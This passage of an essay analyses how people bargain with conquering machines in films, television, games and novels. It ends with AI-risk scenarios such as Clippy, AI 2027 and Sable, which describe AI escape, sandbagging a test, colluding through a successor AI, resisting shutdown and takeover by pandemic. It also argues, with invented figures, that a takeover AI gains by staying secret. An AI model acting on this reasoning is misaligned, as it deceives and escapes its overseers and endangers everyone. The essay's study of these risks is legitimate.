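The machines outside Io have meanwhile made fewer people want to leave the Matrix. A program called the Analyst, who replaced the Architect, has brought Neo and Trinity back to life and keeps them there, close enough to long for each other but unable to remember why. He has found that longing and fear produce more power than contentment does. He boasts that most people have no wish to escape, and as long as hardly anyone does, he can leave the promise of freedom in place.

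### Surrender on New Caprica

Three years after the envoy's bomb in New York, the American television series *Battlestar Galactica*, a remake of a 1978 series, showed a machine occupation in which the conquered people stay awake. The remake had begun with a similar diplomatic betrayal. Its machines, the Cylons, had once been servants of humans and had fought a war to be free of them. After the armistice, humans sent an officer to a space station every year to meet a Cylon representative, but no Cylon came for forty years. In the opening scene, the Cylons finally arrive and blow up the station, and they then destroy the humans' twelve home planets. About 50,000 people escape in a fleet protected by the warship *Galactica*.

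Many of the survivors later settle on a cold, muddy planet they call New Caprica. They have elected Gaius Baltar president because he promised to let them stop running. Baltar is a brilliant and vain scientist whose affair with a Cylon spy had given the Cylons access to the defence computers. A year after the landing, in an episode of March 2006, a Cylon fleet arrives. *Galactica* and the other warship have too few crew to fight, so they flee, and Baltar surrenders.

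This time the Cylons come to govern, because two of their heroes from the earlier war have convinced a majority that the slaughter was a mistake. They want to live alongside people and bring them to the Cylon god. This gives people unusual leverage, because nobody can love a neighbour or accept a religion on a soldier's orders. One Cylon, Leoben, locks the pilot Kara Thrace in an apartment and waits for her to love him. She kills him several times, but each time he comes back in a new body and sits down to dinner.

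The Cylons that look human think at about human speed, and they quarrel, vote, fall in love and misjudge people. The Cylons are not superintelligences, and they won their war by surprise and sabotage. They struggle to govern a settlement of tents. A machine that could persuade people of anything would not have needed to do most of what the Cylons do next.

### The police and the death list

Baltar remains president, at the head of a *puppet government*, in which members of the defeated people hold office and the occupier makes the important decisions. The Cylons also recruit human police, who wear masks when they drag people from their tents at night. The Cylons have plenty of robot soldiers, but human police know their neighbours, and an arrest by another human looks less like conquest. Some recruits want better food or more power. Others, such as a mechanic called Jammer, believe that people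 will suffer less if humans do the policing. That is a respectable reason, but the Cylons benefit from these recruits as much as from the greedy ones.

The resistance, led by *Galactica*'s former second-in-command, Saul Tigh, sends a suicide bomber to a police graduation ceremony. It targets human police because a Cylon who is killed wakes up in a new body with its memories, while a policeman's death is permanent and may discourage others from joining. The bombing also gives the Cylons who always favoured harsher rule an argument against those who wanted to be liked.

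The Cylons respond with mass arrests and bring President Baltar an order to execute prisoners. They could shoot the prisoners without his signature, but they want it because it would make the killings the act of a human government. Baltar refuses. When the Cylon woman who loves him takes his side, another Cylon shoots her in the head and then points the gun at Baltar, who signs the order.

Baltar's only remaining leverage is his power to refuse to sign, and it works only as long as the Cylons care how the order looks. When they force him to sign at gunpoint, the order still appears to have his consent, which is enough for them as long as nobody outside the room knows. At Baltar's trial, after the occupation has ended, his former aide Felix Gaeta falsely swears that Baltar signed willingly. In New York, too, a signature would have given later generations much weaker evidence of the signers'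 wishes than it appeared to.

Gaeta has also been the resistance's secret source inside the government. He leaves the resistance a copy of the death list, and its members rescue the prisoners on the way to the firing squad. *Galactica* soon returns, and nearly everyone escapes in the ships the Cylons had grounded. The bombings made the occupation harder for the Cylons, but people get away because part of their fleet never surrendered.

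Afterwards a secret jury hunts down collaborators and throws them into space. It kills Jammer, although he had helped one prisoner escape the execution. It is about to kill Gaeta when a member realises that he was the secret source. The new president, Laura Roslin, ends the killings with a general pardon. At Baltar's trial, the defence argues that the Cylons would probably have destroyed the settlement if he had refused to surrender, and the judges acquit him by three votes to two. The defence was surely right about the surrender. The death list is harder to excuse, but he signed it with a gun at his head, and a court that condemned him for that would have had to condemn many of its witnesses too.

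### Iraq and Vichy France

The occupation episodes aired in the United States in October 2006, when American troops had been in Iraq for more than three years and insurgents there were regularly bombing police recruits. After following the human side for two seasons, viewers now watched their heroes plan suicide attacks on an occupying army and the local police it had trained. Spencer Ackerman argued in the online magazine *Slate* that month that the series sided with the insurgents, though not necessarily with their methods. Jonah Goldberg, a conservative who had admired the early seasons, later complained in the magazine *Commentary* that politics had ruined the series.

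Ronald D. Moore, who developed the series, acknowledged the resemblance to Iraq but said that he and his writers also had other occupations in mind, including the German occupation of France. The Vichy government, which ruled the unoccupied part of France after the surrender of 1940, is a closer parallel to Baltar than any Iraqi politician. Like Baltar, it argued that its people were better off with their own officials in charge. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, and the Germans deported most of them to their deaths. The Germans had too few men in France to make the arrests easily by themselves.

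Vichy began with some bargaining power because it kept a navy and an overseas empire, and the Germans had reason to fear that both might go over to the British. When the Allies landed in French North Africa in November 1942, German troops occupied the rest of France, and the navy sank its own ships at Toulon to keep them out of German hands. Baltar's government never has that bargaining power, because the warships have left before he surrenders and he doesn't control them.

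### Which arrangements leave people a choice

New Caprica is a much crueller place to live than the Matrix, but its people have more real choices. They know who rules them, and they can hide a neighbour, pass on a list or refuse to join the police. Each of these acts makes the occupation harder for the Cylons, who depend on human help. Baltar, though president, has fewer choices than many of the people he governs.

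People in the Matrix hardly choose to accept the program in the ordinary sense, since they don't know they are choosing. Even rejecting it seldom gets anyone out. Smith speaks of billions of people in the Matrix. If there were only two billion, the one per cent who reject the program would number 20 million, but Zion has about 250,000 inhabitants when the machines attack. The Architect's offer lets one well-informed man decide for everyone else, under a threat that makes one answer almost compulsory. Cypher understands what he is choosing, but he plans to make sure he can never reconsider it.

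Neo's truce is better than these because it lets anyone leave. It would be better still if someone told the people still in the Matrix about it. People get the most in the city of Io, since its machines joined them by choice and might stop helping if people treated them as servants again. Even there, Niobe, the human general in charge, restricts attempts to free people from the Matrix because she fears another war, and she locks Neo up soon after he arrives.

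## Games that begin after the defeat, 1997 to 2019

Unlike a film audience watching Neo bargain with the machines, a game's player needs something to do. Cyberdreams solved this in its 1995 game about AM by giving the prisoners allies inside the machine. Designers who started from a conquered world faced a similar problem, because a machine strong enough to beat every army should be able to defeat the player almost immediately.

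### Conquest by plague

David Pulver's *GURPS Reign of Steel* (1997) is a setting for GURPS, a tabletop system in which a game master describes a world and the players act as characters in it. According to the publisher's page, Steve Jackson Games' *GURPS Reign of Steel*, the game takes place in 2047, after the machines have won, and players can join the resistance. The back cover of the first printing gave the year as 2046, which Steve Jackson Games' *Errata* (1999) corrects.

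In *GURPS Reign of Steel*, the revolt begins in March 2031, when a supercomputer in Manila becomes conscious and names itself Overmind. According to the game's page on TV Tropes, a fan-written guide, Overmind runs simulations of the future, and in every one humanity destroys both itself and Overmind by the 2060s. Overmind decides to get rid of people first, without destroying the machines. It breaks into other supercomputers and makes about a dozen of them conscious.

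The machines secretly make and release diseases for three years before they attack openly. Frightened governments turn to their best computers for cures. The computers pretend to discover treatments for some of the milder plagues and promise more if they can have more laboratories, factories and processing power. Governments hand these over, and the machines use them to make worse diseases. As workers and soldiers die, people build automated factories and robot armies to replace them. Two thirds of humanity is dead by the winter of 2033. The plagues are easing when the machines go to war in the spring of 2034.

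The governments in *Reign of Steel* get a real cure for each concession and don't know that they are dealing with an enemy, whereas the Finns knew it was Stalin who wanted their islands. The governments therefore never ask whether the next request will be harder to refuse. An ultimatum in 2031 would have been a bad move for Overmind, because people could still have switched it off.

The machines revolt 16 years before the game starts and win the war about ten years before, around 2037. Some accounts mistakenly give the date of the revolt as the date of the victory. The war leaves about 40 million people alive, and by 2047 there are 31 million.

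### A treaty among the winners

During the war the machines start to disagree about what to do with people and the planet. Overmind has no authority over the minds it woke. The AIs in Manila, London and Berlin broker a treaty to keep the machines from fighting one another. The treaty, called the Manila Protocols, divides the world among 18 AIs. Each rules one zone, and most take the name of the city where they are based. One has the Moon and another has Earth's orbit. The treaty also sets rules for trade and forbids anyone to create more AIs.

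In 2042, Brisbane's experiments with microscopic machines devastate New Zealand, and the damage nearly spreads further. The others respond with a second agreement, the Brisbane Accord, which bans activities whose effects cross borders.

The machines thus make the kind of bargain with each other that they never offered to people. Each can hurt the others and none is sure of winning, so by Fearon's argument they all gain from a settlement. But they also have a commitment problem. Tokyo has secretly created four lesser AIs, which promptly rebelled, and it hides them for fear of punishment. Beijing has run its own simulations and expects the machines to eventually fight over resources, as Overmind expected people to, so it is building a starship to leave.

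People get most of their leverage from these quarrels. Moscow wants back eastern Siberia, which the treaty gave to Vancouver, so it secretly arms the nomads who live there. New Delhi leaves a resistance movement in Nepal alone because it makes a good buffer against Beijing. Caracas wants a wild Earth and Mexico City wants to destroy all organic life, so Caracas will ally with humans to blow up Mexico City's factories. Humans are useful for this because a guerrilla raid doesn't look like a breach of the treaty.

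This leverage would disappear if the AIs settled their differences, as Colossus and Guardian did when they merged. It could also disappear if they fought openly and no longer needed anyone to hide behind.

### London, Washington and Tel Aviv

London killed most of the people in the British Isles during the war. It keeps the major cities and forbids people to enter the areas around its installations, but it otherwise ignores the survivors, and a British government has set itself up in Bath. TV Tropes describes the arrangement as an unspoken ceasefire. When some children blew up an important robot as a prank, London killed everyone in their village with gas.

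This is deterrence in Schelling's sense, since London only wants people to stay away. Living under it is still dangerous because nobody has told people exactly where the limits are; with a written treaty, the parents would at least have known what to forbid.

People in Britain have almost nothing to offer London, which doesn't seem to need them. They survive because killing them would be a little more trouble than leaving them alone, and nobody can tell how long that will last because nobody knows what London is working on. The government in Bath is quietly preparing to fight London, which seems unwise because London's presence keeps the neighbouring machines out. Zaire, which wants to exterminate people everywhere, already sends disguised robots to provoke London and the humans it tolerates into war.

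In Washington's zone, people live in what remains of the United States. The AI picks the president, though the official story is that someone reprogrammed it to be loyal and it now advises an elected one. One president was executed for refusing to wipe out a rebellious town, and the next ordered the massacre. The AI also replaces awkward officials with android copies. Women must have at least three children.

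Washington lets its subjects believe they are in charge because willing people work better than slaves, and its zone has the highest standard of living on Earth. Neighboring Denver has mined the border to stop its own slaves from escaping there. The willing work of Washington's subjects gives them something to bargain with, but they can't use it while they believe they are in charge. It is unclear how many believe this, because TV Tropes describes most of them as fooled in one passage and only a minority in another. If the second is right, Washington's zone resembles New Caprica, where people knew who ruled them and had to decide how far to cooperate.

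The AI Tel Aviv rules its slaves through religion. It builds robots that look like angels, and human preachers teach that the AI serves God and that suffering is a test of faith. Slaves who believe this need fewer guards. But the resistance in the Middle East considers the claim blasphemy and fights harder because of it. The false angels also provoke people who might otherwise have put up with forced labour, at least for a while.

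Pulver leaves many of the machines' motives open, so each game master can decide, for example, whether London might become an ally. The variety among the machines lets players choose between a spy story and a slave revolt. It is also plausible, because conquerors may agree on winning without agreeing on what to do afterward.

### The price of a planet

In *AI War: Fleet Command* (2009), a computer strategy game by the American developer Arcen Games, two AIs own the galaxy and the player has one planet. The sequel, *AI War 2* (2019), keeps this premise, and its Steam page includes the line "you've already lost the war". The AIs could crush the player at any time but are occupied with other things. The player has to grow strong enough to kill them without attracting their attention.

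A score called AI Progress measures how much attention the player has attracted, and it rises with each conquest. When Shadoz (2011) asked what the score does, in *Real Meaning of "AI Progress"*, Arcen's founder, Chris McElligott Park, replied that a higher score gives the AI more and better ships in each new attack and garrison. Ships already in place do not change. Park's account suggests that the threat grows gradually, with each conquest making the next attack stronger, whereas Rock Paper Shotgun's *The machine starts*, an article on the sequel's release, describes an AI that destroys the player the instant it sees a significant threat.

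*AIP can technically go negative*, a bug report by Ovalcircle from the sequel's test period, gives the point values at that time. Destroying the command station that holds a planet adds 15 points, and destroying its warp gate, which the AI uses to launch attacks, adds 5. Destroying a data centre subtracts 20. The score is never supposed to fall below 10.

Suppose a player starts at 10 and can reach six enemy planets. Two have something worth taking, and a data centre lies further off. Taking a planet and destroying its warp gate requires 15 + 5 = 20.

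| Plan | Working | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Take all six planets | 10 + 6 × 20 | 130 |
| Take only the two useful planets | 10 + 2 × 20 | 50 |
| Take the two, then destroy the data centre | 50 − 20 | 30 |
| Destroy the data centre first, then take the two | 10 + 2 × 20 | 50 |

The last plan wastes the data centre, because a player already at 10 gets nothing for it. Players cannot save up harmlessness. Ovalcircle had found a way round this by accident. After the loss of five data centres, the score sank to −90 out of the player's view, and the next conquest seemed to carry no penalty.

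Some players keep the score very low. A post on Arcen's forum, *ai progress from killing warp gates*, describes a campaign in the first game in which the score stayed between 40 and 60 while the player came within reach of both AI home planets. The player took only planets with a research station or a vital factory, plus a few stepping stones, and usually left the warp gates alone. Because this strategy was too easy, the post proposed raising the points added for destroying a command station to 15 and cutting those for a warp gate to 5. The sequel's test version used the same values.

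Most players are less careful. In a guide to the first game, Arcen Games expects players to have a score of 100 to 300 by the end of the opening phase, after an hour or two, and to capture perhaps 20 to 30 planets before the final assault. Stealth stops working at that point. Destroying the first AI's home planet immediately adds about 100 points and may send its best ships to attack the player's home, which the player's fleet has just left. Arcen therefore recommends attacking both AIs together if possible.

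Schelling used the phrase "salami tactics" for wearing down an opponent's commitment in steps too small to be worth a fight. The player of *AI War* does this for about ten hours. It works because the AI adds up what the player has taken but doesn't consider why the player took it.

### Would a conqueror be so careless?

Some players have found this premise hard to believe. In *Anything that explains why the AI doesn't attack you?*, the nubinator (2021) wondered why a machine would wipe out nearly all of humanity and then let the survivors build an empire. The player argued that the machine knows human history, so it should scout the survivors and strike before they become dangerous. The player would have preferred having to hide from it, by intercepting its scouts or moving from place to place.

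Other players replied that the AI is fighting a far worse enemy outside the galaxy and has left only a garrison behind. One compared people to ants, which nobody goes looking for. Another compared the AI to the Germans in the Second World War, who sometimes had to pull troops from the front to deal with resistance in countries they had conquered. On this view, a data centre gathers reports about rebels, and destroying it keeps those reports from the commanders.

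The distant war explains why the AI sends so few ships, but not why it doesn't look for the survivors. If they have even a one in a hundred chance of killing it, the AI should be willing to use up to a hundredth of its resources to remove that chance. A few scouts would take much less. In the first game, delay is risky for the humans because by default the score rises by one point every five minutes, whatever they do. Over ten hours that adds 120 points, more than the penalty for destroying an AI's home planet. Players disliked the pressure, and Arcen left it out of the sequel.

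Ovalcircle (2018), in *AI control of the galaxy lore question*, asked how the AI could have conquered a galaxy with so many other monsters in it, and quoted a volunteer developer, BadgerBadger, who had written that "the lore exists to serve gameplay". BadgerBadger had first made one of those monsters, a swarm called the Nanocaust, as unstoppable as its story required. It took every planet within about an hour and a half, leaving players nothing to do but watch. He later weakened the AI's reaction to the Nanocaust too, because a realistic one would have killed the player "as an afterthought".

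The normal difficulty setting is level 7. According to LP Archive's *AI War Fleet Command*, a player's illustrated account of a campaign, people generally regard a win at level 10 as a bug.

### Refusing the Reapers

BioWare's *Mass Effect 3* (2012) gives the player a formal choice instead of a chance to exploit the enemy's inattention. The Reapers are enormous intelligent starships that return every 50,000 years to harvest the galaxy's advanced civilisations and turn them into new Reapers. They have reached Earth, and no fleet can beat them. The player's character, Commander Shepard, persuades quarrelling species to build the Crucible, a device that many earlier victims worked on but none finished in time.

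At the end, Shepard meets the Catalyst, the AI that controls the Reapers and appears as a child. It says that living beings always build machines that turn on them, and that the harvests preserve each civilisation before its machines can wipe out all organic life. The Crucible has made other solutions possible. Shepard can destroy the Reapers along with every other artificial mind, die to take control of them, or merge organic and synthetic life everywhere. A player who has prepared badly gets fewer options.

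Shepard has leverage because the Catalyst cannot carry out any of these solutions itself, but the player has no way to use it. Shepard can't ask the Reapers to stop firing during the conversation or to spare the friendly machines. Shepard also has good reason to distrust the offer. The Reapers can influence people's minds, and two of their most important victims were Saren, who came to believe in a union of flesh and machine, and the Illusive Man, who thought he could control the Reapers. Two of the three solutions are close to what those men wanted. The endings show every option working as the Catalyst described, though Shepard could not have known this beforehand.

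Many players hated the endings, partly because their decisions across three games seemed to make so little difference. In June 2012 BioWare released the Extended Cut, a free extension that explained the outcomes more fully and let Shepard refuse, either by rejecting all the options or by shooting at the Catalyst. The Catalyst answers "So be it", the Crucible shuts down, and the Reapers finish the harvest. A record left by Shepard's friend Liara helps a later civilisation escape the same fate.

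Refusing is a terrible choice. It sacrifices everyone Shepard has promised to protect, and the later civilisation would have been just as safe if Shepard had destroyed the Reapers at once. The option still belongs in the game because, without it, the player could only choose from a list drawn up by the enemy. BioWare was also right to make refusal fail. A speech about freedom does not change the strength of the two fleets, and players had been told for dozens of hours that people could not win by fighting.

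### Cortana's terms

In *Halo 5: Guardians* (2015), by the American studio 343 Industries, the ultimatum comes only at the end, and the player cannot answer it. Cortana had been the AI companion of a soldier, the Master Chief, since the series' first game. AIs of her kind break down after about seven years, and she had apparently died in *Halo 4* (2012). She survived by reaching the Domain, an information network that an ancient species, the Forerunners, left behind, and it cured her.

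Cortana now believes that AIs should take over the Forerunners' duty to look after all living things. She wakes the Guardians, gigantic machines that the Forerunners used to police other species and that can cut off power across a planet. She then promises the galaxy an end to war, hunger and pain for those who accept her rule, and "great wrath" for those who refuse.

Cortana's terms are roughly the same as Colossus's, but her collaborators are machines. She offers other human-built AIs a cure for their short lives, and many join her. They already run ships and colonies, so humanity loses control of much of its infrastructure. More of them might have stayed if people had looked for a cure themselves, or at least given the AIs some reason to expect one. Roland, the AI of the warship *Infinity*, stays loyal anyway.

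The player spends the last mission rescuing the Master Chief's squad, whom Cortana means to lock away for ten thousand years. *Infinity* then flees from Earth as a Guardian arrives. Because this is a shooting game, 343 Industries supplies thousands of robot soldiers to fight, but defeating them has no effect on the ultimatum. This fits the idea of an ultimatum better than a menu of replies would have, though some players may have felt that the important part of the story happened without them.

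### A lie to buy time

In Guerrilla Games' *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), humanity lost about a thousand years ago. The player controls Aloy, a hunter in a world of small tribes and animal-shaped machines who gradually learns what happened to the people before her.

In 2064 a swarm of military robots stops obeying orders. The robots can copy themselves and turn living things into fuel. Ted Faro, whose company made them, sold them without any hidden means of shutting them down. This disaster, the Faro plague, involves no superintelligence. The swarm consumes people along with every other living thing and makes no demands of them. It will strip the planet in little more than a year, and breaking the codes that control it would take decades.

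A scientist, Elisabet Sobeck, designs a plan around that gap. After everyone has died, an AI called GAIA will work on the codes, shut down the robots, rebuild the living world and raise new people. Humanity can get the months needed to build GAIA only by slowing the swarm, so General Herres and other leaders arm civilians and send them to fight. They tell the public that Sobeck's project, Zero Dawn, is a weapon that will win the war if people can hold out, and nearly everyone dies believing that victory is close.

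Kecskemeti's losers surrendered because a last battle would have gained them nothing. Here surrender is impossible, and the last battle gains something other than what the people fighting it expect. Herres can argue that they would have died within the year anyway, and that if they had known the truth, they might have stopped fighting before GAIA was ready, and there would never have been people again. But he took away their choice of how to spend their remaining time, and some of them would surely have fought for the real plan. He couldn't find out how many without telling them, and if too few had agreed, he couldn't have taken back what he had said.

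The lie seems defensible on balance, because nobody outside the project could have used the fact Herres hid, and he recorded a confession. The two governments that lied about Colossus's missile attacks hid the one fact that might have helped people resist. Faro shows the danger of leaving such power with a few people. Safe in a bunker, he destroyed the archive that would have taught the new humans their history and killed the scientists who might have restored it.

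The plan works because the swarm has nowhere to go once it has eaten everything. It shuts itself down to wait, and GAIA eventually breaks the codes. Guerrilla does not let the player reverse the old defeat, but Aloy can win a smaller war against HADES, a program trying to wake the swarm again.

### The same worlds without a player

Novelists and film-makers shape their machines to suit a plot, but game designers also have to leave room for a player whose decisions they don't control. One way to judge how much this has changed a machine is to imagine its world with nobody playing. London would go on ignoring villages, Cortana would make the same speech and the Faro swarm would eat the same forests. The AI of *AI War* would behave differently, as BadgerBadger more or less admitted. The Catalyst is harder to judge, because it needs someone to operate the Crucible but has little reason to let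 one exhausted soldier choose the future of the galaxy.

*Reign of Steel* comes closest to giving its players choices that the defeated would really have. Moscow, for example, would arm Siberian nomads whether or not any of them were player characters. But players usually play the lucky few who have escaped the camps, and most people under Vancouver or Denver would not have those choices.

Players of *AI War* can also reload a saved game after a mistake and read the AI Progress score on the screen, advantages that no resistance would have. The parents in London's zone had to guess how much their ruler would tolerate, and they found the limit when it responded with gas.

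## Takeovers too fast or too quiet to resist, 1994 to 2026

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer takes over almost as soon as it can, so nobody has a chance to resist. Williams, an American programmer, wrote the book in 1994 and 1995 and published it online in 2002. The computer, Prime Intellect, has to follow Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. It discovers how to rearrange matter at will and cures the sick, including Caroline, a very old woman dying of cancer. It then moves all of humanity into an artificial world where nobody can die.

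Prime Intellect needs no army because it can change anything directly. Williams explains on the novel's website that he had to assume the universe is itself a big computer, which a machine could learn to operate. Such a machine needs nothing that people could withhold. Like Williamson's humanoids, Prime Intellect acts out of concern for people's safety, but unlike them it will grant almost any wish except a permanent death. Caroline turns dying into a sport by making contracts with Prime Intellect that forbid it to rescue her until she is dead, after which it brings her back.

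Caroline has no power over Prime Intellect and gets her contracts only because the Second Law requires it to obey people when it can do so safely. The same set of laws also defeats the machine. She and Lawrence, the man who built it, argue that it has harmed people by changing the world, and it breaks down over the contradiction. The two then find themselves on an Earth with apparently nobody else on it, a risk nobody had asked the rest of humanity about.

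### The Eschaton's one rule

In *Singularity Sky* (2003), by the British writer Charles Stross, a superintelligence called the Eschaton grows out of Earth's computer networks and moves nine-tenths of the population to other planets without asking them. It leaves a message saying that it is not a god but has one rule: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone." This means nobody may use time travel in a way that could change the Eschaton's past. Ships in the novel can travel faster than light, which makes time travel possible, and someone could use it to prevent the Eschaton from existing. The Eschaton destroys those who try, along with many people who live near them.

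This is an unusually clear case of deterrence in Schelling's sense. Unlike London in *Reign of Steel*, the Eschaton states its limit and otherwise leaves people to run their own governments and even fight their own wars. It imposes the ban because people still have a way to hurt it, and it has to tell them about the ban because nobody can obey one they have never heard of.

The Eschaton backs its threat with sabotage. An empire called the New Republic sends a battle fleet on a route that loops through time, to arrive before its enemy is ready. Martin Springfield, an engineer who secretly works for the Eschaton, has tampered with the ships so that they will arrive too late to break the rule. He is a collaborator, but he is hard to condemn because the Eschaton might otherwise have destroyed the empire's planets.

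### The Quiet War and a loud one

The British writer Neal Asher sets many of his novels in the Polity, a rich and peaceful society that AIs govern. The essay *Quiet War* (2026) quotes a passage from *Brass Man* (2005) about how they came to power. In the novel, people had always had contempt for their human leaders, and they soon noticed that AIs were better at running everything. The AIs slowly took political and military power, and few people objected, since "it is very difficult to motivate people to revolution when they are extremely comfortable".

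The Quiet War has no day of surrender, so the two sides never negotiate terms. People could have asked for terms early on, when the AIs still needed them to hand over each ministry and fleet. But each handover probably looked sensible by itself, and anyone who demanded guarantees in return for better hospitals would have seemed ungrateful. People's comfort has lasted because the AIs choose to provide it. If the AIs changed their minds, people who had long since given up governing would find it hard to make them continue.

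Some fiction still depicted open war. In *Robopocalypse* (2011), by the American roboticist Daniel H. Wilson, an AI called Archos kills the scientist who made it and turns the world's cars and household robots on their owners. It puts many of the survivors in labour camps and operates on some of them. Its first victories come by surprise, but it then has to fight people who know what it is. They win after about three years, partly because a group of humanoid robots break free of Archos's control and join them. Archos says that it values life and wants to study it, which may explain why it leaves so many people alive to fight.

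### Three stories by people who study AI risk

Researchers who worry about AI have also written takeover stories, in which the machines avoid that kind of war. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of experts who expect people to lose control of superintelligence. Some imagine an AI that cooperates at first and then suddenly turns on people. Others think people will gradually give up control as AIs replace them in the economy and politics. The researchers' stories cover both possibilities.

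Gwern Branwen, an American essayist who writes about AI, describes the fastest of these takeovers in *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). A researcher starts a routine experiment and goes out to a bar. Overnight, the model comes across an old text about a rogue AI called Clippy, notices how closely its own situation matches the story, and begins to act as Clippy would. It copies itself out of the company's computers. Hiding for years would be safer if nobody had noticed the escape, but Clippy can't be sure of that, and a single copy would not survive a search, so it acts at once. Within days it has spread to about a billion devices. People shut down large parts of the internet to stop it, but this hurts them more than it hurts Clippy, and within a month nobody is left who can threaten it.

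A government AI called LevAIthan detects Clippy in time. Its designers kept it safe by having people check every stage of its reasoning, which also makes it slow. It tells its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys", the only blunt demand in the story. They don't have the authority to do that, so they order a second run to make sure, and Clippy destroys LevAIthan before the run finishes.

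The machines move more slowly in *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters and writers (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The group, which included the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, tested its ideas in about 25 role-playing exercises. The scenario has two endings, the darker of which is called the race ending. In it, a fictional American company named OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. With a Chinese rival only two months behind, a committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

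Agent-5 becomes an adviser that officials can't imagine doing without. By the end of 2027 it might be able to seize power openly, but people could probably still switch it off if they tried. Instead it uses ordinary politics, trading favours, giving excellent but slightly biased advice, and breaking the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

Meanwhile, China offers the United States large concessions in exchange for a pause in AI development. The Americans refuse because they think they are winning. The two countries' AIs bargain more successfully. Their aims differ, but neither wants to fight the other, so they persuade their governments to sign a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace both AIs. The governments believe Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it serves the two old AIs.

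This arrangement avoids the commitment problem. Neither AI has to trust the other's promise, because the successor will itself want to keep the bargain. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own computers that already run the new AI, as well as everything the other side has. People have no such protection, since they cannot rebuild Consensus-1 to share their goals and do not know that they need to. Consensus-1 gives them several months of luxury and then, in 2030, kills almost all of them with a disease because they are in the way of its factories, though it keeps scans of their brains.

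Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, put a third story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells the story chapter by chapter. The AI, Sable, is not yet a superintelligence when it escapes from the company that made it. During a test, it deliberately avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous and then unproved conjecture, because a proof would attract too much attention.

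Sable can't simply make itself smarter, because an altered version might want different things, which is the same problem its makers had with Sable. It also needs human workers to keep its computers running. So it wants people fewer and weaker, but not yet gone, and it causes a pandemic that only its copies can treat. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. People respond by giving Sable every AI chip in the world and letting robots take the jobs of the dead, much as the governments in *Reign of Steel* hand their laboratories to the machines that are poisoning them. Three years after its escape, Sable learns how to improve itself without changing its aims. It no longer needs anyone, and the last people may die simply because its power plants overheat the planet.

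### Why none of them gives a warning

People have leverage over Sable for those three years because technicians maintain its computers. An ultimatum from Sable would reveal what it is, and the technicians could then stop work.

The main reason to expect no warning from a clever machine is that it rarely gains by giving one. A weak machine keeps quiet because people would otherwise switch it off. A machine strong enough to do without people has nothing to demand from them. A machine in between, which needs people but could probably survive a fight, can often get their help by paying, advising or lying to them, and they will work better if they don't know they are losing a war.

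Some invented numbers show how strong this reason can be. Suppose a machine that works in secret has a 95 per cent chance of winning. If it issues an ultimatum, it is certain to win if people give in, but has only a 60 per cent chance if they fight. The ultimatum is then the better choice only if people are more than 87.5 per cent likely to give in (0.875 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.95), and few conquerors could be that confident about an enemy they had never threatened.

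Colossus, by contrast, is in a known location and controls missiles but cannot do physical work itself. It wants people to stop fighting one another, and they could hardly obey without knowing about the order. The Eschaton also has to publish its rule to get what it wants.

The argument depends on secrecy being likely to work. If the machine in the example had only a 50 per cent chance of winning in secret, it would do better to announce itself, even if people were certain to fight. Agent-4 is caught, and it survives by two votes. If the committee had voted the other way, Agent-4 might have threatened people or offered them a deal, because it would have had little left to hide.

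### Objections, replies and revisions

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagreed about how much the Sable story proves. Lawfare, an online magazine about law and security, called the book's central claim unproven because it depends on three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, found the story more dramatic than it needed to be. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the book almost completely in his own *Book Review*, but would add "probably" before "Dies" in the title.

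Yudkowsky and Soares had expected complaints about the plot. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they say that the story is not a prediction and that any detailed account of the future is unlikely to come true. For example, if a plot has ten turning points and each has an 80 per cent chance of going the way the writer says, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance. They think the ending is much more certain than the events leading to it, just as anyone can predict that a far stronger chess program will beat a person without being able to predict its moves.

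*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* responds to readers who find Sable's rise too quick by explaining that the story is an especially slow version, chosen so that people could follow it. The company could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story might then have skipped straight to the superintelligence. *Why did you pick this setup?* suggests other openings, including one in which AI progress stalls for years and one in which it never makes a sudden leap. Doubters are invited to write an equally detailed story with a happy ending.

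This answers the complaint about details, but not *Lawfare*'s. Having many routes to an outcome makes it more certain only if they don't all depend on the same doubtful step. If an AI with the wrong aims would usually fail to take over, ten stories in which it succeeds are no better evidence than one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the stories can't settle this, and rely on the arguments in the first part of the book.

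The video channel AI in Context later filmed the Sable story for a much larger audience. According to its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the channel simplified the plot to fit a 40-minute video and changed some of Sable's abilities to make it more like existing AI systems. In the book, for instance, Sable thinks in long lists of numbers that its makers can't read.

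Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a different objection to *AI 2027*. In "My response to AI 2027" (July 2025), he pointed out that the people in the race ending have cures for most diseases by 2029 but apparently no better defence against a pandemic than people had in 2025. Technology that good ought to protect cities from infection as well. This criticism is fair for a world in which many groups control the technology, but it is weaker against the scenario as written, because Consensus-1 would have designed the defences.

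Its authors have revised it too. In November 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published. Their median estimates had been somewhat later. In 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a new scenario in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. It also reconsiders the happier ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is disloyal and shuts it down, and suggests that an AI in that position may resist. Both changes make bargaining more likely, because an AI with close rivals can't wait for years, and one that people have caught has to act.

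### Back to the missiles

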